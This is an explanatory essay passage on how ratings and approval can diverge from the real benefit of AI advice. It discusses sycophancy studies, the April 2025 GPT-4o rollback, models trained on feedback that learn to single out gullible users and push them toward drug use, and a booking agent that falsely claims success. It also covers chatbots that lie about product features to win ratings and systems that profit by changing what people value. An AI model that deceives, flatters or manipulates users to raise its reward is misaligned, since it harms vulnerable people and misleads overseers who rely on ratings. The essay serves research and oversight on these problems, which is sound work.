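Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated it from 1 to 5 for respect, satisfaction and trust. The last two columns show how much higher each version scored than the objective one after statistical adjustment.

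| Version | Correct after pressure | Cleared both parties | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions answered 53–54% of general knowledge questions correctly when no one pressed them, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave in rather than its underlying accuracy. The objective version was the most reliable under pressure, but people liked it least and trusted it about half a point less than the ordinary assistant.

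Making the assistant more sycophantic than usual did not detectably change its ratings. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated opinions 72–80% of the time on three sets of test questions, so it may have been agreeable enough for most people. A developer looking only at approval would see little difference between the last three versions, although their accuracy under pressure ranged from 60% to 9%.

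Participants in this study did not knowingly choose wrong answers. The accuracy scores came from factual questions, while the ratings came from policy discussions in which participants had no reason to notice factual errors. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its opinions, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement. If so, developers could narrow the gap by training models to disagree more politely. With only about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed small differences.

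People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% of those with the ordinary assistant, although this difference became uncertain after correction for the number of tests. Opinions changed about equally often with all four versions.

In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. The final emails were of similar quality whichever version people used. Sycophancy may do little harm in a task as simple as complaining about the wrong headphones. If so, approval would be a reasonable guide for such tasks.

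### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with other changes such as those to the model's memory of past chats and its training data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

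An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 1.5 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the flattering reply is 0.5 points behind overall. If each has half the weight, it is 0.25 points ahead, and training will favour it even though neither signal has changed.

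Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. They seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems.

The warning came from experienced staff who talk to each new model before its release. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Despite their unease, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

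By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

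The episode is good evidence that approval can rise in a developer's tests with real users while the model gets worse. It is weaker evidence about the rating buttons, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment separating their effects. People eventually caught the problem. Before release, expert testers had noticed something that did not show up in the measurements, but they could not say precisely what it was, and nothing in the process required OpenAI to act on a vague concern.

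OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good. The second promise is probably more important, because a sycophancy test can only catch a fault that someone has already identified.

A small test with users could also easily miss some of the people who were harmed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the withdrawal, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. Few users would make such a request, so replies like that would barely affect an average rating.

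### Learning whom to exploit

A model can also learn to behave badly only towards the people who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. It talked to the simulated users, each exchange received a rating, and training made well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

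They tried four settings, and in each one the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded some kind of bad behaviour.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Supporting a user who wants to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs | To encourage violence, theft and drug use, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking travel | Not mentioning that the booking had failed, which the user could not see | To say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
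| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying cigarettes | The user taking that step and at first enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks and steer the user towards it |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the opinion implied by the question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some conversations about risky steps, though it already tended to agree about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared after only a few cycles and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in models from another family, Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters.

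It isn't plausible that everyone who confides in a chatbot wants encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Each user had a short background description, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others could make up their own minds.

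Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged them to do harmful things, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The same model gave opposite advice for two descriptions that were almost identical except for the user's character. The result also held when the descriptions did not say that the gameable users were gullible, so the model could learn from other differences between the groups.

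When the researchers let the model reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, although its training had not included any such reasoning. Written reasoning does not necessarily reflect how a model reaches its answer, but such justifications could mislead anyone who reads a system's explanations to check its concern for wellbeing.

### Safeguards that partly failed

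Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety examples, which reward harmless answers, to the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the model's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since the harmful models often scored no worse than the original. When only 2% of users were gameable, any difference in scores disappeared.

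Another safeguard used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the trained model still became harmful, apparently by generalising from the borderline conversations that the filter let through.

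In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely saying that a trip was booked, a lie users would eventually have discovered. Instead, the model learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather. This manipulation is harder to notice because a user who decides not to travel never discovers that the booking failed.

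### Do simulated users prove anything?

One could object that the researchers built the result into the experiment, since they told simulated users to reward harmful advice and the model then learned to give it. They concede that the simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, and they call the setting about risky first steps unrealistic.

Their main defence is the 2% result. The argument requires only that some people reward bad advice and that the model can recognise them. Real people may give a good rating because they enjoy being supported, because the harm comes later or because they can't see what the system did. Testing the process on real people would also be expensive and would mean deliberately training a chatbot to exploit vulnerable users.

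They also cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence from real people, but its training set-up had faults, and it did not test whether models single people out. Cheng and colleagues' experiments and the GPT-4o episode are better evidence that real users reward unhelpful agreement, though neither shows a model learning to treat a vulnerable minority differently.

The simulation therefore shows that if a group of users rewards harmful replies and leaves recognisable clues, ordinary training can produce a model that identifies and exploits them, without anyone intending it. It remains unknown how many such users exist, how consistently they reward harmful replies and how clear their clues are. The researchers wrote the background descriptions to differ, so real users might be harder to tell apart. But a commercial assistant that remembers months of conversations would have far more information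 about a user than a short description provides.

How precisely a model can exploit a rater's weaknesses depends on how much information it has about that rater. It usually has none about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. A user reveals a good deal about themselves in the conversation they are about to rate, which could let the model target them individually. The town's panel is in between. Its members are strangers at first, but a system that the same twelve people rate every year could learn that one is easily swayed by emotional appeals and another never questions figures in a spreadsheet.

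### What the average leaves out

Suppose the system in the town advises all 20,000 residents, and 400 of them (2%) reward harmful encouragement. Using invented ratings out of ten, these 400 give encouragement a 9 and sound advice a 5, while everyone else gives sound advice an 8 and encouragement a 2. The true value for every resident is 8 for sound advice and 2 for encouragement.

| What the system does | Average approval | Average true value | True value for the 400 |
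|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.94 | 8.00 | 8 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Encourages only the 400 | 8.02 | 7.88 | 2 |

The system gets the highest approval by treating the 400 differently. If it could not tell residents apart, harmful encouragement would sharply lower its ratings, and training would quickly remove it. The ability to personalise advice is useful in itself, but it also allows harmful encouragement to raise approval. The average gain is only 0.08 points, but training can still reinforce the behaviour because it doesn't lower the ratings from the other 19,600 people.

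Publishing separate averages for different groups can reveal this kind of problem when the people who suffer are also dissatisfied, as they might be if the system neglected a poor neighbourhood. But here the 400 give the system a 9, so they would appear to be its best-served residents. A panel that interviewed 40 residents at random would have a 45% chance of meeting none of the 400, and any it did meet would probably praise the advice.

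Inspectors would have to read what the system told these people rather than rely on their ratings. Williams and colleagues found that a language model could do part of this reading. It recognised the open encouragement in the therapy setting but often missed the subtler steering in the travel and risky-step settings. Inspectors also have to cover the kinds of conversation the system trained on, because a general set of test questions may never include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

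The average also leaves out other people, such as the person owed an apology in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. If two neighbours in the town each ask the system about their quarrel and it tells both they are right, it may earn two good ratings while making each less likely to apologise.

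## Approval before and after the consequences are known

If those two neighbours rated the system again a year later, after losing a friendship, they might be much less pleased with it. People usually rate advice as soon as they get it, so this rating, called foresight feedback, depends on what they expect to happen. Hindsight feedback comes after people have seen the consequences, real or simulated. People misjudge their future feelings even when nobody is influencing them, and a system that gives advice can also change what they expect.

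### The forecast inside a rating

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied this problem with chatbots that help people choose what to buy. Customers who rate a chatbot at the end of a chat have not yet used the product, so their rating depends on how good they expect it to be. The chatbot can get a better rating by helping them buy something better or by making them expect more from what they buy.

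Let *s* be a possible state of the world, such as "this television has the resolution I need", and let *U(s)* be how well things go for the customer in that state, given what they decide to do. In simplified form, the foresight value *F* and the hindsight value *H* are

*F = Σ b(s) × U(s)*

*H = Σ w(s) × U(s)*

where Σ means adding up over all the possible states. The weights *b(s)* are the probabilities in the customer's mind after the chat. The weights *w(s)* come from a separate simulator that has not seen the chat. What the chatbot says can change the customer's decision, which affects both *F* and *H*. It can also change *b(s)*, which affects only *F*.

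### Buying a television

In one of the paper's test cases, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but its description doesn't mention resolution. The customer can't see these details and has to ask the chatbot.

Liang and colleagues measure the true utility of the customer's decision as follows. Leaving without buying anything scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying something suitable scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. If B turns out to lack 8K resolution, the possible decisions score as follows:

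| Decision | True utility |
|---|---|
| Buy C | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| Buy A | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Buy nothing | 0 |
| Buy B | −1 |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

Suppose the customer thinks that B has 8K resolution with probability *q*. The foresight value of buying it is then

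*F = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1*

If the chatbot says it doesn't know B's resolution, and the customer puts the chance that B has 8K at 30%, buying B seems to be worth −0.4. If the chatbot says that B has 8K, and the customer is 95% sure that it does, buying B seems to be worth 0.9.

The incentive to lie is greatest when the shop has nothing suitable. A customer who gets honest advice then leaves with a score of 0, while one who is 95% sure that a lie is true expects 0.9 and gets −1. In one such test case, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

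### Training on simulated outcomes

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer them for the sake of a rating can be unethical, so Liang and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customers and simulate what happened to them. Each simulated customer talked to two shops' chatbots and made a decision at each shop. In ordinary training, the customer then said which chatbot had given better service. In the hindsight version, the customer learned whether the purchases met the requirement before making that judgment.

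The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training in each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. These are the shopping results for a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers converted satisfaction to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
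| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The chatbot ended up with nearly perfect ratings but a true utility below 0, the score for sending every customer away with nothing, so it was worse than no chatbot. With hindsight feedback, the chatbot was modestly useful. The other two settings showed the same pattern.

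The researchers then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked one version about the products' features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers then chose to keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

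| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots similar immediate ratings, and the ratings diverged only after people found out what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a person's first rating had no detectable correlation with the true utility of their decision.

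The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and nobody spent their own money or had to live with the television. It is still good evidence that a chatbot can learn from simulated customers to mislead real ones, and that knowing the outcome changes people's verdicts. The simulated customers seem to have been realistic for this task. In a separate check of ten scenarios with 30 people each, the majority always preferred the same shop as the language model.

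### Why a faulty simulation can still help

A simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to discourage lying. Suppose no television in the shop is suitable, and the simulator wrongly reports a successful purchase 20% of the time. A chatbot that talks the customer into buying one has a hindsight value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, compared with 0 for honest advice. Lying scores higher than honesty only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time. The chatbot can't make such errors more common by sounding confident, because the simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the customer.

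But it can still exploit errors already in the simulator. If the simulator wrongly treats every television of a certain brand as having 8K resolution, training will favour recommending that brand. A panel that overrates new buildings creates the same problem.

The protection against lying disappears if the chatbot's claims reach the simulator. A false statement that B has 8K resolution could then appear as fact in the simulated outcome, and the customer would judge no better in hindsight than in foresight. Liang and colleagues avoid this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. They expect their method to benefit from more capable simulators, even ones not aligned with human interests. That is plausible as long as the simulator isn't rewarded for favourable ratings. A system that both wrote the simulation and was rewarded for approval could score best by simulating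 happy customers, whatever it had advised.

A shopper can check whether a television has 8K resolution by reading the product description, but no description can confirm how a family will be doing ten years after moving to a new estate. If the town's system showed the panel a simulation of those ten years, the panel would have to judge the simulation much as it judges the system's other reports.

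How far ahead the simulation looks also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that, when raters compare two ways of behaving after seeing *N* steps of the consequences, the part they have not seen can change the difference in value by at most

*γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)*

Here *r_max* and *r_min* are the best and worst possible rewards in a single step, and *γ* is how much each step counts compared with the one before. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and *γ* is 0.9, the total can't exceed 10, and everything after the first 50 steps can add at most about 0.05. If *γ* is 0.99, the total can reach 100, and the steps after the first 50 can add about 60. A short simulation is therefore enough only if the distant future counts for little, which is hard to accept when judging a whole life.

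### Mistakes that people never discover

The hindsight-trained chatbot could also give poor advice without being caught. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the chatbot named only the first and said that nothing else qualified. The customer bought it, for a true utility of 770/950, or 0.81. The racks did adjust, so the customer had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues explain that customers in this version of the training learned only about the item they had bought. In another version, they revealed everything about all three items, but people seldom learn that much about the options they turned down.

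Real conversations suggest that people can also miss much more serious mistakes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or a record of actions that go against their values. In some conversations, for instance, Claude agreed that ordinary technical glitches proved the user was under surveillance. In others, it declared a user's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages for the user to send word for word.

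Language models classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read people's private exchanges. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle, at about 8% of those conversations.

To find out whether people liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a second set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held across subjects, so a tendency to give better ratings when talking about relationships does not fully explain it.

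The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. The share of thumbs up was well below average where users seemed to have acted or made value judgements against their own values, but still above average where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. In the larger set of conversations, some people had ended relationships or lost money because of such beliefs. Most of them went on believing even after seeing these consequences, and did not think anything was wrong with the advice.

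Part of this contrast arises because the researchers identified regretted actions from remarks such as "it wasn't me", and false beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Someone who writes the first is naturally less likely to give a thumbs up than someone who writes the second. The finding still matters to anyone who trains on ratings, because the ratings are wrong in exactly the cases where people have not recognised the mistake. People can correct a rating in hindsight only if they notice that something went wrong and connect it with what the system did.

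### What the ratings can't settle

A conversation with disempowerment potential has not necessarily harmed anyone. A person who copies an apology word for word may have meant all of it, and may have needed help writing it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer to others. They could not follow people from one conversation to the next or find out how the same people would have rated a different answer. Only some users leave ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation.

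The classifications are also approximate, so the measured rates are rough. More than 95% of the classifications came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe". The share of rated conversations that were potentially disempowering rose during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

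Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would reinforce this behaviour. They invented 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. They generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then selected among them with a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The share of disempowering replies among those selected did not change substantially as the number of candidates grew.

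This result is more reassuring than the thumbs-up rates, because selection did not strongly favour the bad replies. But it didn't remove them either, even though better ones were often among the candidates. The model that labelled the replies sometimes gave different labels to nearly identical ones, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The test is also weak evidence about reward models trained only on raw user ratings.

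### Advice that people follow

Even people who correctly remember what happened may not know whether advice helped them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies and interests.

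Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. People followed advice more than 60% of the time even when the stakes were high. Yet the two groups' wellbeing, measured with standard questionnaires, did not detectably differ. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem had felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies.

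The researchers also asked for a rating in hindsight: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had not. Their wellbeing had also improved more, but both differences were just as large in the control group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Such a person could feel better and mistakenly credit the advice.

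The trial shows that following advice and being glad of it afterwards is weak evidence that the advice itself helped. It doesn't show that AI advice is useless. It compared two uses of a chatbot, with no group that went without a conversation, and 20 minutes is a short time in which to change someone's wellbeing. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies and relied on people to report what they had done.

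### Company that people miss

Longer use gives people more experience to base their ratings on. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and behaved as though they wanted a relationship with the user.

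In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically train on overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

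More experience corrected some of the error in the first ratings. But people still preferred the warm versions at the end and had become more attached to them. Users of the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended than users of the cold versions did, by about 6 points out of 100, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants wanted the AI more while liking it less.

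The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or on social health, which covered loneliness and connections with other people. The estimate for emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations either way, so any effect over the month was probably very small. This compares warm AI with cold AI, not with having no AI to talk to. The warm versions did put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the weeks. On a hedonist view, the better mood counts in favour of warmth even if nothing else improved.

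### When the cost appears somewhere else

In a three-week trial of sycophantic AI, ratings did not fall as people gained experience (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). The researchers assigned 1,364 people in the United States to four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters over 12 sessions, each with a different version of GPT-4o (sycophantic, neutral or challenging), and the fourth used no AI. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

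Users of the sycophantic version consistently felt better after their conversations than users of the other two versions, and found the conversations more helpful. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. But they were less satisfied with their social life away from the AI, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. They spent about as much time with other people as before. The statistical analysis suggests that they were less satisfied because the AI had come to seem almost as understanding as the people they knew.

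This effect is small and was not one of the study's main measures. The sycophantic version also made no detectable difference to users' general mood compared with the other two. But if the effect is real, users' ratings of the chatbot would not reflect it even after weeks of use. Someone who finds their friends a little disappointing has no obvious reason to blame the chatbot, and may even rate it higher by comparison.

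In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who counted only the choices would not know that people had chosen it because they felt understood.

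Effects of this kind can build up with use, however good each answer is. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people through five daily conversations about relationships. Some talked to models with memory of earlier sessions or a profile of them, and others to a model with neither. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to people more than personalisation did. Everyone in the study used AI, so some of these changes may have come from answering the same questions every day. But a test based on single conversations could not have detected them.

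### Students' ratings of their teachers

Approval can also fail to match later results when no AI is involved. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigned students to professors at random, so good students could not pick the best teachers. All students in a course followed the same syllabus and took the same exams. After introductory calculus, all students, including humanities students, had to take more advanced courses that built on it.

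This let the researchers judge each calculus professor by students' evaluations, their results in the course and their results in later courses. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better evaluations, but those students tended to do worse in later courses. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth for evaluations.

The same professor ranked seventh for results in the introductory course. Those results came from common exams that all the professors marked together, so measures that aren't based on opinion can also mislead in this way. Carrell and West point out that professors saw the exam in advance and could spend class time on material that would raise marks without leaving lasting knowledge. Students tended to do better in the introductory course if their professor was less experienced, but better in later courses if their introductory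 professor was more experienced.

The evidence is strongest for calculus at one unusual institution. In an earlier version of their paper, which reported on all subjects together, Carrell and West found only that evaluations predicted later achievement poorly. Even this weaker finding would be a problem for universities that use evaluations to decide whom to promote.

Asking the students again a few years later might not have helped much. A student who struggled with engineering would have had to work out how they would have done with a different calculus professor. Carrell and West could estimate this because random assignment gave each professor a comparable group of students. The town's panel could compare neighbourhoods in a similar way, but only if the town had assigned its plans to neighbourhoods at random and the panel returned years later to see how the residents were doing.

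## When the judged system changes what people value

A panel that returned after several years would also have to check whether the system had changed what the residents want. Suppose residents have six of the ten things they care about. The system can raise that share to 100% by providing the other four or by persuading people to stop caring about them. Ratings would rise either way, and persuasion might be easier.

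The errors described so far make approval differ from true value. But if what is good for people depends on what they want, as desire theories hold, changing their wants can change the true value too. The residents could be right that their lives are going well by their new standards, even if something was wrong with how they came to have those standards.

### A model of changing values

Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person can be in various "cognitive states", written *θ*, which include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each state has its own reward function, *R_θ*, so the same action can receive different scores depending on which state's function is used. The system's action at each step may change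 both the outside world and the person's cognitive state.

If one course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the system should take it. Otherwise the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which reward functions count.

In one example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone at each step. At first, Bob rates a step −100 if he is shown them and 10 if he is left alone. Seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, showing him the theories every time totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, by the values he holds at each step, while leaving him alone totals 30. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him.

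### Ten steps in the town

Suppose the town's system plans ten steps ahead. Serving the residents' present values scores 0.6 a step, or 6 in total. The system could instead spend two steps changing those values, scoring nothing, and then satisfy the new ones completely for eight steps, at 1.0 a step. This plan scores 8 in total by the new values. If each of the last eight steps scores only 0.2 by the old values, the plan's total by that measure is 1.6.

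To compare all the rules that Carroll and colleagues discuss, we need three more numbers. Suppose that serving the old values is worth 0.3 a step by the new values, and that if the system did nothing, each step would be worth 0.5 by the old values and 0.2 by the new.

| Course | Total by the old values | Total by the new values | Total by the values held at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve present values | 6 | 3 | 6 |
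| Change values, then serve the new ones | 1.6 | 8 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose values count. They give different answers here:

| Rule | Values that count | Best course |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those people have at the start | Serve present values |
| Real-time reward | Those people hold at each step | Change values |
| Final reward | Those people hold at the end, applied to every step | Change values |
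| Natural shifts | Those people would have had without the system | Serve present values, if they would not have changed |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those people hold at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Serve present values |
| Myopic reward | Those people hold now, looking one step ahead | Serve present values |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the set |
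| ParetoUD | Every set that people could come to have | Serve present values |

Under ParetoUD, the system may act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of values. Among the options that pass, it must not choose one if another is better under some values and worse under none. Serving present values passes because it scores 6 against 5 for doing nothing under one set of values, and 3 against 2 under the other. Changing values fails because it scores only 1.6 under the old values, less than doing nothing. Serving present values would also fail if it scored only 0.1 a step under the new values, and the system would then have to do nothing.

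Six of the eight rules can favour leaving the residents' values alone, but that doesn't make those rules safe in general. The initial-reward rule can lock people into whatever they valued at the start. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the rule requires the system to keep him one, and to change him back if he starts to doubt his beliefs. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he will ask for more of the same.

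The initial-reward rule can also make people miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. A system that follows the rule helps him become a poet, and must keep encouraging him even though he hates it.

Under the real-time rule, whether the system changes the residents' values depends on how far ahead it looks. Over *H* steps, changing their values earns *H* − 2 and serving their present values earns 0.6*H*, so changing them earns more when *H* is greater than 5. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who has two possible sets of values and cannot return to the first after adopting the second. A system that looks far enough ahead will cause the change if the average reward per step is higher in the long run with the change than it could be without it.

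Planning only one step ahead isn't a reliable remedy, because a system that does so will choose clickbait, which gets more attention at first but later loses the reader's trust. YouTube explored longer-term planning partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF most resembles the final-reward rule. A rater compares answers after reading them, just as the town's panel votes after its tour, so an answer can score higher by changing the rater's mind. Under that rule, a single step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, because the converted Bob gives his conversion 100, while the unconverted Bob gives being left alone only 10.

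These toy examples show what each rule can lead to, but not how often. Applying several of the rules also requires a clear idea of what would happen if the system did nothing. That is easy to imagine for a chatbot, which people can switch off, but much harder for a system that already runs the clinics and buses. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values count.

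### Learning to want less

Philosophers have long discussed changes of this kind under the name "adaptive preferences". Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes these as preferences people form in response to their circumstances, typically by scaling back what they want to what they can probably get. In the classic example, a fox decides that some grapes are sour because he can't reach them, not because he has learned anything about them. The philosopher Jon Elster argued that such preferences are not autonomous.

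The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried that people who have lived with poverty or oppression for years may say they are satisfied because they have stopped hoping for anything better. A government that went by their answers would conclude that they needed little help. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that critics often give this as a reason not to treat happiness as the measure of wellbeing. Nussbaum (2001) argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some of people's existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, whether or not existing preferences support them.

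A contented person can fairly object when an expert says their contentment doesn't count. According to Breakey, few writers are willing to dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. Adjusting to what one can't change is often sensible, and the Stoics thought it wise. Outsiders also have a poor record of judging other people's contentment, as Riis and colleagues' study of dialysis patients showed. A panel that cited adaptive preferences to dismiss those patients' reports would have repeated the outsiders' mistake.

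A resident's contentment is good evidence of how she feels, and respecting her means giving her feelings weight. But it is weak evidence that the town serves her as well as it could, because she might have grown equally content with less. This matters most when the system itself limited her options, because her high rating then rewards the system for neglect she has got used to.

### The approval of a fully informed person

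One way to avoid relying on the values people happen to have is to count only the approval they would give if they knew all the facts. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author illustrate the appeal of this theory with someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water. They also explain why the theory needs care. A person who knew everything would not want to look up when a film starts, but someone who wants to see the film should look it up.

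Peter Railton's 1986 version deals with this by making the informed self an adviser. He says a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of them, who made no mistakes in reasoning, would want them to want in their actual situation.

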